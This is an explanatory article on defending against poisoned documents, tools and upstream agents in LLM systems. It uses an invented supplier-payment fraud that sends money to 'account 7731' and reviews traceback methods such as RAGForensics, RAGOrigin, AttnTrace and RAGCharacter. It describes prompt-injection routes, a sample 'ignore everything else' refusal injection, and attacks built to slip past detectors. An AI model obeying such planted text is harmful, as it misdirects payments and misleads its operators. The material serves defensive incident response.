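# Quarantining poisoned retrieval sources, tools and upstream agents in LLM systems

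## What it means to quarantine a document collection, a tool or an agent

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. Companies often connect one to document collections it can search, tools it can call, and agents, which are other LLM-driven programs that do part of a job and pass on the result. Each of these is a component, meaning something that supplies text to the model. The model cannot reliably distinguish information from orders in what it reads, so it may obey a sentence phrased as an order, whatever the source. An injection is text that an attacker plants in what the model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions or repeat the attacker's claim.

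An operator who discovers that an injection has entered the system must find the component that carried it and decide what to do with it. Quarantining the component means cutting it off from the running system while keeping it and its records for examination and possible return to use.

The term "quarantine" comes from the handling of infected files. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines it as storing files that contain malware in isolation "for future disinfection or examination". *Quarantine Suspicious Files* (2025), from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes moving the file somewhere with strict permissions, logging where it came from, analysing it, and then deleting or releasing it. A collection or an agent is harder to quarantine than a file because, by the time anyone isolates it, other parts of the system may have read what it supplied and be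 acting on it.

### An invented purchasing system

The following example is invented, including the supplier, the figures and the attack. A manufacturer runs a purchasing assistant that drafts payments to suppliers. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means that it fetches relevant texts from a collection and uses them to answer. It retrieves from a policy collection, which staff write, and a supplier collection, which a crawler fills from the web. Its two tools are a mail tool and a bank-detail checker run by an outside firm. It also reads summaries from a research agent that follows the trade press. The research agent is an upstream agent, meaning that another agent reads its output. Finished drafts go to a payment agent, which holds the bank credential and makes the payments.

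The attacker wants the money owed to one supplier, Norvale Fittings. In a short injection, the attacker claims that Norvale has changed banks, that payments for all its invoices now go to account 7731, and that somebody has already verified the change.

In the document route, the attacker puts this on a web page, and the crawler copies the page into the supplier collection. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) formalizes what happens next. A retriever R takes a query q and picks the k most similar documents, D_q, from the knowledge base D. The generator G then produces the answer y = G(q, D_q) from the query and those documents. The planted page enters D on the day of the crawl but can affect an answer only when it ranks in the top k, which may first happen weeks later, when someone asks about a Norvale invoice. In the paper's model, D mixes public and private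 documents. The manufacturer keeps the two separate, so its operator can cut off the supplier collection and still have the policies.

An attacker using the tool route can write in two places. One is the tool's reply, such as a message from the bank-detail checker that the old account is closed and the current one is 7731. The other is the tool's description, which the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool. This description can change after the company has approved it. It is commonly in the model's context even during tasks that never call the tool, so it can affect more tasks than a page in a document collection can. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists an attack in which a malicious description leads an agent to fetch secrets through its other tools and conceal the transfer. A malicious description of the bank-detail checker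 could therefore show up as odd behaviour by the mail tool.

In the upstream route, the research agent reads the planted text on a trade-news site and writes in its summary that Norvale moved its banking this spring and now uses account 7731. The assistant receives this summary, which may no longer contain the attacker's wording. If it doesn't, searching the assistant's inputs for that wording will find nothing.

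*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) isolates this last route in an experiment with a chain of four agents (planner, executor, specialist and validator), where only the planner is contaminated at the start. Any contamination found in the later agents must have passed from one agent to another through shared state, returned tool calls or messages. All four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the experiment cannot show how a chain of newer or mixed models would pass the same text along.

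### Why the component that acts is often not the carrier

All three versions end with the payment agent paying account 7731. The bank's log shows a valid credential and a well-formed payment. Nothing is wrong with the payment agent, and a fresh copy put in its place would pay the same account the next morning.

Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case similar to Norvale. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit that applied to the job. The sub-agent's tool receives a valid credential and executes the request. The service at the end of the chain can verify who called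 it but has no way to detect that a stranger's email caused the call.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes one threat as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended" and lists a compromised sub-agent as a separate threat. An operator needs this distinction to decide what to quarantine. If an attacker controls the payment agent, that agent belongs in quarantine. If the agent merely acted on a false draft, isolating it stops the loss but leaves whatever supplied the draft connected.

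Automatic detection, like a hurried operator, can mistake an affected agent for the source of the poison. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores agents for suspicion and then explores outwards from those with the highest scores. In one of the paper's case studies, with GPT-4o-mini agents, the attacker had poisoned the memories of some agents, but every agent the scorer picked as a starting point had only absorbed the poison from others. The exploration then found all the true sources, but also wrongly included one harmless agent. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

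The operator may still be right to stop the payment agent first. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agentic AI, recommends that the operator act on suspicion alone, revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its queues and taking snapshots before working out how the attack got in.

### How quarantine differs from the other responses

Quarantining the supplier collection means that the assistant's retriever stops searching it and the crawler stops writing to it, while the documents and the index stay on disk. To quarantine the bank-detail checker, the operator removes the tool and its description from the list given to the model, refuses any calls to it, and keeps the description, version number and call log. To quarantine the research agent, the operator pauses it, withholds its summaries, including any still queued, from every reader, and preserves its memory.

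Filtering a message is a smaller step than quarantining a component, because it removes one passage and leaves the component connected. A sample playbook in the *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, calls for re-ranking or removing retrieved content when it contains injected text from the web, but for taking an agent offline when its configuration is malicious. In the Norvale case, a filter that removes the sentence from today's search result does not catch a second page that words it differently.

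Deleting an item removes the danger but also destroys evidence, and it is hard to undo if the page turns out to be Norvale's genuine notice to its customers. The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before any containment. Its playbook for poisoned retrieval data calls for temporarily removing the suspect item from the search index, sending it to human reviewers, and rebuilding the index once they have decided.

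Revoking a credential removes the power to act but leaves the false information in place. The payment agent can no longer pay, but the assistant still reads account 7731 and may still send that number to a clerk who pays by hand. Shutting the system down prevents this, but it also stops payments to every other supplier, and a careless shutdown can wipe working memory that the investigation needs.

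Quarantine is a form of what NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards institute's general guidance, calls containment, which keeps an incident from expanding. Eradication removes the attacker's foothold, for example by deleting malware, and recovery returns systems to normal use. These categories overlap in practice. NIST gives disabling a breached account as an example of eradication, while the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, in guidance on AI incidents, lists revoking an agent's tokens as an immediate containment step. A response will usually combine several measures, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists quarantining documents, revoking leaked credentials, rolling back model versions and deleting unsafe memories as separate entries in one runbook. Quarantine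 differs from deletion in that the operator can reverse it. The Isle of Man guidance calls for all containment to be reversible, which is useful in the first hours of an incident, when the operator may well have isolated the wrong component.

### The operator's four questions

To find what carried the injection, the operator traces back from the bad payment to the draft, and from the draft to everything the assistant had read before writing it. This depends on what the manufacturer logged beforehand. The Coalition for Secure AI's list of what to log includes the retrieved documents, the tool calls and an identifier that links the steps of one session. If the manufacturer had kept only the finished drafts, the operator could not tell the three routes apart, since each leaves the same draft with the same wrong number. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* warns that the root cause can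 also be a combination of input text, model behaviour, retrieval state and tool execution. The planted page did harm only because the retriever ranked it highly, the model relied on it, and no step compared the new account with the old one.

The forward search looks for everything that has already read the poisoned material. The assistant may have written three Norvale drafts, mailed one of them, and saved the new account number to its memory. For this stage, the Isle of Man guidance suggests asking which sessions the incident touched, which records the system accessed, which tools it called, and whether anything left by email or upload. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) runs both the forward and backward searches over a single record of what each agent read. Its main experiments start from an alert that already names the true source, and it tests the backward search separately,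 so its results are mainly about containing an injection whose source is already known.

The operator can isolate only the one page, every page from the same website, or the whole supplier collection. The operator also has to decide separately what to do with the drafts waiting at the payment agent, because isolating the collection does not recall them.

*When can the component come back?* NIST recommends checking restored assets for signs of compromise and fixing the root cause before production use. It also suggests considering how long a containment measure should last, such as an emergency workaround to be removed within hours, a temporary one to be removed within two weeks, or a permanent solution. If analysis does not settle whether an item is malicious, CISA's procedure requires someone to weigh the risks and either delete the item or release it. This will probably happen more often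 with text than with malware. A page announcing that Norvale has changed banks can look the same whether Norvale or a thief wrote it, so the operator may have to telephone Norvale to check.

### Terms for tests and results

| Term | Meaning | Example from the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Running a recorded task again with something removed or changed, to see whether the bad output recurs | Without the supplier collection, the Norvale draft shows the old account again. |
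| Provenance record | A log of which later step read which output | Draft 52 used the research summary of 10:15, and the payment agent read draft 52. |
| Tainted | Said of any output or agent that has read suspect material, directly or through others | Draft 52 is tainted even if its account number is correct. |
| False positive | A harmless item that a method wrongly flags | The method flags Norvale's real price list. |
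| False negative | A harmful item that a method misses | A second page naming account 7731 stays in the collection. |
| Attack success rate | The share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output or action | In 40 of 100 test runs the draft names account 7731. |

Replaying a task may not identify the poisoned document. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a model will not generally give the same output twice, even for the same input. At the 40% attack success rate in the table, an operator who removes a harmless document and replays the task once will see a correct draft 60% of the time, and may wrongly blame that document. Even five correct drafts in a row would occur by chance about 8% of the time (0.6 to the fifth power), if the runs are independent. The operator also has to disconnect the mail tool and the payment agent during the test, or the replay will send real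 money.

Zhan and colleagues count a step as tainted if it is one of the fault's starting points or if it read an output after that output had become tainted. Suppose the research agent read the planted news page at 10:00. Its 9:40 summary is clean, but its 10:15 summary is tainted, as is any draft that used the later summary. Taint also spreads through shared memory, so an assistant that keeps memories of earlier conversations carries it into the next one. Unless a step declares which inputs it used, Zhan and colleagues' system treats it as having used everything it received. This is cautious, and some of the work it marks as tainted will not have been influenced by the injection.

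Success and error rates depend on the unit being counted. Yan and colleagues measure the attack success rate per agent and separately score whether the whole task survived the attack. If the research agent and the assistant both repeat account 7731 but the payment agent rejects the draft, the attack has succeeded on two of three agents even though the attacker receives no money. False positive rates also change with the unit, since one wrongly flagged collection may contain ten thousand harmless pages.

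### Narrow cuts and wide cuts

A quarantine can be too narrow to cover all the work that the injection has already tainted. If the operator removes only the planted page, the saved memory and the waiting drafts still contain the account number. A quarantine can also be so wide that it stops unaffected work. The assistant consults the supplier collection for nearly every task, so halting everything downstream of that collection would halt most purchasing. Zhan and colleagues observed both failures in a running smart-home system. Blocking a bad schedule at its source after another agent had read it still let 13 wrong lamp commands through per run. Blocking all device commands also stopped an automation agent that had never read the schedule.

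A provenance record narrows the choice by showing which drafts were written with the planted page in context, though some of those drafts may not use the false account number. The manufacturer's operator might reasonably quarantine the supplier collection, hold all of those drafts, copy the saved memory before clearing it, and release the remaining payments. Staff would then have to look up new suppliers by hand for some days. If the attacker had planted a second, unnoticed page about a different supplier, drafts written with that page in context would still go out.

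## Experiments that trace a wrong answer to poisoned documents

Suppose a clerk reports that the purchasing assistant gave account 7731 for Norvale Fittings, and the operator suspects the supplier collection. The collection may hold millions of texts, of which perhaps one or five led to the answer. Researchers who build methods for finding such texts usually plant poisoned texts in a public collection themselves, so they know which texts are bad and can count every miss and false alarm. An operator can hardly do that after a real attack. But the researchers also choose the attacks, so their accuracy figures hold for the kinds of text they planted, and real attackers may write differently.

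### RAGForensics, which judges one text at a time

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built RAGForensics, which they call the first traceback system for RAG. It starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It needs to read the collection and send queries to the retriever and the model, but it needs no access to their internals, so it also works with commercial models. The procedure is a loop:

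1. The retriever fetches the K texts most similar to the question.
2. A judging model reads the question, the reported answer and one of the texts, and decides whether that text pushes towards that answer.
3. The system removes every text that the judge flags and lists the rest as harmless.
4. The retriever fetches the top K again from what remains, and the loop continues until the list holds K harmless texts.

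Suppose K is 5 and three of the first five texts are poisoned. After those three are removed, the retriever returns the two harmless ones and the texts that had ranked sixth, seventh and eighth. If any of the new texts is poisoned, the loop runs again. When it ends, the next person to ask the question gets five texts that the judge has cleared.

The prompt instructs the judge to ignore its own knowledge and whether the text is correct. Checking facts would help little with Norvale's bank account, because no model has learned it. The researchers also feared that a safety-trained model might refuse to deal with a harmful answer instead of assessing where it came from.

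Formally, the aim is to choose a set of texts D_p to remove from the collection D so as to minimise

(1/|Q|) Σ 1[ LLM(R(q_i, K, D \ D_p), q_i) matches t_i ]

Here Q is the set of reported questions, t_i is the wrong answer to question q_i, R(…) is the set of K texts retrieved after the removal, and 1[…] equals 1 when the new answer matches the wrong one and 0 otherwise. The expression is the share of reported questions that still get the attacker's answer. It does not penalize removing harmless texts, and an operator could probably bring it close to zero by emptying the collection, so the false positive rate matters just as much.

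The experiments used the question-answering datasets Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, and tested three attacks. The first two are versions of PoisonedRAG, in which a model writes a plausible false passage and puts the target question in front of it so that the retriever ranks it highly. The second version also tunes that opening against the retriever. The third attack replaces the false passage with a command. For each attack on each dataset, the researchers collected 50 questions on which the attack had succeeded. They planted five texts per question, set K to 5, and used GPT-4o-mini both to answer and to judge.

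Across the nine combinations, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly. It wrongly flagged 0.4% to 2.7% of harmless texts and missed 0% to 3.2% of poisoned ones. Simpler methods did worse; asking the answering model which texts it had used missed 17% to 33% of the PoisonedRAG texts, though almost none of the commands. A test for improbable wording, with its threshold set above the score of every sampled harmless text, missed all the poisoned texts on Natural Questions because they read like ordinary prose.

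The false positive rate here covers only the texts that the loop examined. On Natural Questions, for instance, a 0.8% false positive rate with no misses gave 99.6% accuracy, which is possible only if about half of the judged texts were poisoned. The false positive rate therefore can't be applied to a scan of a whole collection, where almost every text is harmless.

Removing the flagged texts mostly ended the attack but often did not restore the right answer. The attack success rate fell from 100% to zero on two datasets and to between 6% and 12% on HotpotQA. The share of correct answers was then 80% to 84% on MS-MARCO, 52% to 56% on Natural Questions and only 40% to 54% on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues raised that share to between 96% and 100% by adding a verified text for each question, wrapped in a tag that the model was told to prefer. This works only if somebody already knows the right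 answer and the operator keeps the tag from attackers, who could otherwise use it.

### RAGOrigin, which compares texts with each other

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a successor to RAGForensics that all seven of the original researchers worked on. RAGOrigin collects a few dozen suspect documents, scores them in three ways, and splits them into a poisoned and a harmless group.

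To collect the suspects, the system ranks the collection by similarity to the question and cuts the ranking into blocks of K texts. It gives the model one block at a time, as if that block were the search result, and a second model checks whether the new answer means the same as the reported one. The search stops once half of the blocks tested so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If m_j is 1 when block j reproduces it and 0 when it doesn't, the system stops at the first i for which

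m_1 + m_2 + … + m_i = i/2

The following run has K = 5, with poison in the first two blocks.

| Block tested | Reproduces the wrong answer? | Reproduced so far | Failed so far | Texts collected | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 5 | No |
| 2 | Yes | 2 | 0 | 10 | No |
| 3 | No | 2 | 1 | 15 | No |
| 4 | No | 2 | 2 | 20 | Yes |

The system checks more than the first five texts because a poisoned text in sixth place would move up once the operator removed the ones above it. The extra blocks also supply harmless texts for comparison.

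Each suspect text u then gets three scores. In the formulas, q is the question, r is the wrong answer, and a token is a word or part of a word.

- **Embedding similarity:** ES(u) = sim(E(q), E(u)). E turns a text into a list of numbers, and sim measures how close two such lists are. This is the retriever's own measure.
- **Semantic correlation:** SC(u) = (1/n) Σ log P(q_j | u, q_1 … q_(j−1)). A small open model reads u and then predicts the n tokens of the question. The score is high when the text makes the question easy to predict.
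- **Influence on the answer:** GC(u) = (1/m) Σ log P(r_j | u, q, r_1 … r_(j−1)). The same model reads u and the question and then predicts the m tokens of the wrong answer.

To illustrate the third score with invented numbers, suppose the model splits "7731" into two tokens. After reading the planted page, it gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so the average log probability is about −0.46. After reading an ordinary price list, it gives them 0.02 and 0.01, for an average of about −4.26. The average is higher after the planted page because that page makes the wrong account much easier to predict.

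The three scores have different scales, so the system standardises each one by subtracting its mean over the suspects and dividing by its standard deviation. The responsibility score is the average of the results, RS(u) = [z(ES) + z(SC) + z(GC)]/3, where z marks a standardised score. The k-means clustering algorithm then divides the responsibility scores into two groups, each centred on its own average, and the system labels the higher group as poisoned without needing a preset threshold.

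Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on seven datasets. Five are question-answering sets with 2.7 to 8.8 million texts each, one merges three of these into a collection of 16.7 million, and one contains open-ended questions. They used fifteen attacks, nine of them in the main test. The other six included three written to evade RAGOrigin. GPT-4o-mini again answered the questions, and they used 100 successful cases of each attack on each main dataset.

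In the main test, RAGOrigin classified at least 97% of texts correctly, wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless texts, and missed essentially none of the poisoned ones. Once the flagged texts were removed, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs, compared with 1.3 to 1.4 seconds for an ordinary answer, and cost at most $0.0004 in fees for the commercial model. On Natural Questions, each of the three scores, used alone, wrongly flagged up to 10% to 15% of harmless texts under some attacks.

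Attacks designed to evade it added harmless text to the poison, added poison aimed at another question, or added a string optimised to lower SC and GC. On Natural Questions, these attacks raised the false positive rate to at most 4% and caused no misses. An attacker cannot easily lower ES as well, because the retriever would stop finding the text.

The experiments favour the method by planting five texts for each question by default, enough to fill all five places in the search result. The thief in the Norvale example planted only one page. The first block would probably still reproduce account 7731 and the second would not. That would leave one poisoned text among ten, and k-means might well group some harmless texts with the planted page.

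### Two findings about RAGForensics that seem to conflict

In the first paper, Zhang and colleagues report that RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of the poisoned texts under two attacks designed to fool its judge. In one attack, each poisoned text included a sentence claiming that it would lead to the correct answer. In the other, the attacker inserted the correct answer into the poisoned text. In the second paper, Zhang and colleagues write that RAGForensics becomes ineffective when the link between text and output is weak or deliberately obscured.

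The second paper's data suggest that the attacker's aim matters more than disguise. Five of the nine main attacks push the model toward a specific false answer, and the other four make it refuse to answer. The ranges below cover all five main datasets.

| Attacker's aim | Poisoned texts missed by RAGForensics | Poisoned texts missed by RAGOrigin | Harmless texts flagged by RAGForensics | Harmless texts flagged by RAGOrigin |
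|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific false answer | 0–7% | 0% | 2–13% | 0–3% |
| A refusal | 36–88% | 0% | 0–5% | 0–3% |

Both evasion attacks in the earlier paper were variations on poison with a specific false answer, so they belong in the first row. When the later paper's three kinds of disguise were added to such poison on Natural Questions, RAGForensics missed at most 13% of it. That is more than it missed without the disguise, but far less than it missed on refusals.

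In an example from the second paper's appendix, the judge wrongly labelled a planted text harmless. The text was a repeated question about elephants, followed by an instruction to ignore everything else and reply only that the model cannot provide false or misleading information. Its explanation was that the text merely restated the question and that the reply was a standard disclaimer. RAGOrigin found the text because all three scores were high. Neither paper tests a judging model released after 2024, and a current one might well recognise such an instruction.

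RAGForensics has another problem with refusals. To tell an attack from an ordinary model error, it removes the flagged texts and repeats the question. If the wrong answer comes back, it classifies the case as an ordinary error. But 55% to 97% of the refusal attacks still worked after RAGForensics had removed the texts it flagged, so this check would misclassify most of them as ordinary errors. An operator who sees the same wrong answer again should consider that the trace may have failed.

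RAGForensics would probably be good enough to trace a planted bank account, but RAGOrigin has much stronger evidence for cases where an assistant suddenly refuses to discuss one supplier. That evidence comes from the team that built RAGOrigin, though, and both systems ran mainly with a small model from 2024.

### TracLLM and AttnTrace, which trace within what the model read

An operator with good logs already has the exact texts the model read before it answered, but still has to rank them by how much each contributed. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) call this context traceback in *AttnTrace*. It doesn't need a retriever, so it also applies to long reports, tool replies and stored memories.

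Some methods change which texts the model sees and measure how the probability of the bad answer changes. The simplest gives the model one text alone. Leave-one-out gives it everything except that text. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages how much a text adds to that probability over all possible combinations of the others. In an invented example with two poisoned texts, the bad answer has probability 0 without them and 0.8 with both.

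| How the two texts work | Score of each text alone | Score of each by leave-one-out | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Only both together work | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Testing each text by itself misses pairs that cause the wrong answer only together. Leave-one-out, which removes one text at a time, misses duplicates because the remaining copy still produces the wrong answer. The Shapley value catches both cases, but 50 texts have about a quadrillion combinations, so nobody computes it exactly. TracLLM reduces the computation by repeatedly searching for the part of a long context that affects the answer, and it combines all three kinds of score. It still usually takes minutes per answer.

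AttnTrace avoids most of these repeated runs by using the model's attention weights, which govern how strongly each earlier token affects the next one. It gives an open model the instruction, the texts and the finished answer together. For each token in a text, it averages the attention from all the answer's tokens across all the model's layers. It then averages only the five tokens with the most attention in each text, because averaging over the whole text works poorly when attention gathers on a few tokens such as full stops, as it tends to do.

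The second difficulty is that several texts pushing the same answer share the attention between them. Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound for this. In the simplest case, where m tokens look identical to the model, none of them can receive more than 1/m of the attention, so each of five copies gets at most a fifth. To counter this, AttnTrace draws 30 random samples, each with 40% of the texts, and scores the texts in each sample separately. Its final score for text t is

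score(t) = (1/30) Σ 1[t is in sample b] × a_b(t)

where a_b(t) is the five-token average in sample b. A given poisoned text appears in about 12 of the 30 samples, and in roughly six out of ten of those, any particular second copy is absent.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. In one test, they hid an instruction five times in documents of about 10,000 to 18,000 words, split into 100-word pieces. In the other, they added five poisoned texts per question to a collection, from which the retriever fetched 50 texts. Each method had to select five texts. Precision is the share of selected texts that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious texts that are selected.

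| Test | Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Each text alone | 0.94–0.98 | 0.77–0.83 | 4–5 |
| Hidden instructions | TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.77–0.84 | 359–645 |
| Hidden instructions | AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.78–0.85 | 19–44 |
| Poisoned texts | Each text alone | 0.74–0.87 | 0.75–0.87 | 2 |
| Poisoned texts | TracLLM | 0.78–0.89 | 0.79–0.89 | 96–144 |
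| Poisoned texts | AttnTrace | 0.89–0.96 | 0.89–0.96 | 6–9 |

Recall stays below 0.86 in the first test partly because an instruction can be split across two pieces. Five instructions may therefore touch more than five pieces, but the method can flag only five. The simplest method scores within a few points of TracLLM and runs in seconds. An operator short on time might start with the simplest method and use a slower one only if removing the flagged texts doesn't change the answer.

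AttnTrace needs attention weights, which commercial providers do not reveal. For closed models, Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B's attention weights to trace the answers those models had written. With three poisoned texts per question in Natural Questions, the attack succeeded against GPT-5 in 42% of cases. Removing the five texts that AttnTrace identified reduced this to 4%, the same rate as without an attack. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate fell from 51% to 11%, compared with 3% without an attack, so some poisoned texts had remained.

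AttnTrace can also help when no user has complained. In one test, DataSentinel, which detects injected instructions, flagged every harmless long document. When AttnTrace first picked the three most influential pieces of text and DataSentinel examined only those, the false positive rate dropped to 6%, but the combination missed up to 21% of the attacks, depending on their type.

Wang and colleagues left RAGOrigin out of their comparisons, saying it works only for RAG systems. The accuracy figures for RAGOrigin and AttnTrace can't be compared either, because the number of texts RAGOrigin flags varies, while AttnTrace always flags a fixed number.

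### Poison spread over several documents

A method that scores texts one at a time relies on a bad text looking bad alone. An attacker can try to get around this by splitting the poison across several texts. Suppose the thief plants one page saying that Harrow Finance now collects all payments for Norvale, and another saying that Harrow Finance uses account 7731. Neither page gives a bank account for Norvale. A judge given only the first page has nothing to link it to account 7731, and a judge given only the second may treat it as a routine notice from another firm.

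The objection applies to RAGForensics because it evaluates each text separately. It also applies to one part of RAGOrigin, the GC score, which measures how a single text affects the answer. RAGOrigin's block test uses five texts at once, but only to select suspects.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on poisoned texts that cause a wrong answer only when combined. In their example, one text states that Tim Cook is Apple's chief executive in 2024, that Sam Altman is chief executive in 2026, and that the current year is 2024. The other contains an instruction to answer only for 2026. The model answers correctly when given only the first text, but names Altman when given both. RAGOrigin classified 96% to 100% of texts correctly and missed at most 2% of the poisoned ones.

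AttnTrace and TracLLM were tested on a similar pair of malicious texts. One text reports a true fact from Wikipedia and a false one from an entertainment magazine, and the other instructs the model to believe the magazine. AttnTrace found 99% of these texts in about 9 seconds, and TracLLM found 91% in 150 seconds. Precision was only about 0.4 because each method had to name five texts and only two were malicious. An operator who removed all five would also remove three harmless texts.

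These results are encouraging, but the pairs were fairly easy to spot. In both experiments, every planted text began with the target question, which makes it look relevant even if it says little about the answer. One text in each pair also stated the false claim in full. The two Harrow Finance pages have neither feature. They are also harder for the attacker to use, since the page with the account number never mentions Norvale and may not rank high enough for the assistant to read it.

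Testing texts in combination would answer the objection more directly, but the number of runs rises quickly. Fifty retrieved texts form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Leave-one-out needs only 50 runs and would expose a simple pair if the attacker planted no spare copy of either page. If the operator finds and removes only the page with the account number, this answer stops, but the page about Harrow Finance stays in the collection. The attacker then needs only one new page to complete the pair again.

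### False reports and wrong answers without poison

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin both assume that the report that starts the trace is correct, so someone who reports a correct answer as wrong can make them implicate honest documents. If the thief complains that the assistant gave Norvale's real account, RAGForensics looks for texts that would lead the assistant to give that account and, as instructed, ignores whether they are correct. It would therefore flag Norvale's genuine pages, and RAGOrigin would give the same pages high scores for influence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in RAGOrigin and recommend that a person verify the result. Honest but inexact reports did little harm to RAGOrigin, which still classified at least 98% of texts correctly on Natural Questions when users' reports only paraphrased the wrong answer.

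Another difficulty is that k-means always produces two groups, even if every suspect is harmless or every suspect is poisoned. RAGOrigin's data show the second case. When the suspects were limited to the first five texts, which under some attacks were nearly all poisoned, the clustering split the poisoned texts and labelled some of them harmless. It missed up to 80% of the poisoned texts. The block search prevents this by adding harmless texts to the suspects.

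To identify wrong answers that poisoning didn't cause, Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the mistake comes from the model itself and the trace can stop. They collected 100 ordinary errors from each dataset, and the check recognised 97% of them. They don't report how often the check misclassifies a real attack as the model's own mistake. That could happen when the attacker only wants the assistant to say that it doesn't know, since a model asked about a private supplier without documents would probably say that too.

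The check also covers only errors the model makes from memory. If an honest but outdated page gave Norvale's old account number, the model could not repeat that number without the page, so RAGOrigin would go on to label some group of texts as poisoned. The outdated page needs to be removed, but the operator would be wrong to conclude that somebody had planted it. AttnTrace has a similar limitation, because it returns a fixed number of texts whatever caused the answer.

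These methods help little against untargeted poisoning, where the attacker doesn't care which wrong answer comes out. Both RAGForensics and RAGOrigin look for texts that push towards the reported answer. If the planted texts cause a different random error each time, one report is little help in finding them. Both teams leave this problem to future work. RAGOrigin also handles only single questions. In a longer conversation, the wrong answer may have come from something the assistant read several turns earlier, which a search based on the latest question may miss.

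## Choosing between removing a document, a source and a whole collection

A trace produces a list of suspect texts, but the operator still has to decide how much to remove, from one sentence to a supplier's whole collection. Some of these options may not be available. For example, the operator can't remove everything from one website if the index doesn't record where its pages came from.

| Cut | In the purchasing system | What the system must have recorded at ingestion |
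|---|---|---|
| Passage | The sentence naming account 7731 | Document identifier, and where each indexed piece starts and ends |
| Document | The planted page | Document identifier and version |
| Contributor | Every listing that one account posted on a trade directory | Origin and contributor |
| Feed | Everything crawled from that directory, or everything since a given date | Origin and ingestion time, plus earlier versions if the operator wants to go back to them |
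| Collection | All supplier pages | The collection that each indexed piece belongs to |

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) splits a database by source, where a source can be as small as one social media account or as large as a news website. Recording the smaller unit is safer because an operator can group accounts by website later, but can't identify individual accounts if only the website was recorded.

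An attacker can fake the author's name and date on a planted page, so the system has to record each document's source itself. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, assume that an attacker controls every field in which a document describes itself, and rely only on a source identifier that the system attaches at ingestion.

The record also has to follow any text that the system derives from a document. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about UK building rules. It builds a graph of the things its documents mention and writes a short description of each. When a filter blocked an official amendment that was missing from the approved list, the amendment's wording still reached the model through those descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable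 cases. The filter let the descriptions through because they carried no record of the document they came from, and poisoned text reached the model the same way.

### Removing a passage and keeping the rest

Cutting a passage makes sense when an attacker has added a sentence to an honest document, such as a comment under Norvale's genuine product page. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, built a system called RAGCharacter to find such sentences. During normal operation it logs the retrieved texts, the exact prompt, the answer, and the character positions of each text within the prompt. After someone reports a bad answer, it masks parts of that prompt and runs the model again:

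1. It finds the highest-ranked text that contains the bad answer, masks those words and replays. If the bad answer disappears, the search stops.
2. Otherwise it masks up to five whole texts, one at a time, and picks the one whose removal weakens the bad answer most.
3. Within that text, it tests up to five sentences and then up to twelve shorter spans.
4. It halves the best span up to six times, but never below four characters.

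If the bad answer persists, the system keeps its masks in place and repeats the process, for up to three rounds. The first step is often enough, and it takes one extra call to the model.

Cui and Liu used the Natural Questions and MS-MARCO datasets, five poisoning attacks and six models. They added a span-finding step to RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, which normally flag whole texts. The table gives the range across the five attacks, averaged over the four open models (two Gemma models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5). Overlap is the number of characters shared by the marked and planted spans, divided by the number in either span.

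| Method | Overlap, Natural Questions | Marked text that was harmless | Overlap, MS-MARCO | Marked text that was harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGCharacter | 0.84–0.97 | 0–13% | 0.74–0.93 | 0–18% |
| RAGForensics with span step | 0.29–0.70 | 29–71% | 0.19–0.63 | 33–81% |
| RAGOrigin with span step | 0.30–0.81 | 18–71% | 0.30–0.68 | 31–69% |

Cui and Liu use "false positive rate" to mean the share of marked text that is harmless. It can't be compared with the share of harmless documents that a method wrongly flags. There is also little evidence for newer models. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 88% to 97% of the attacked questions, which left few bad answers to trace.

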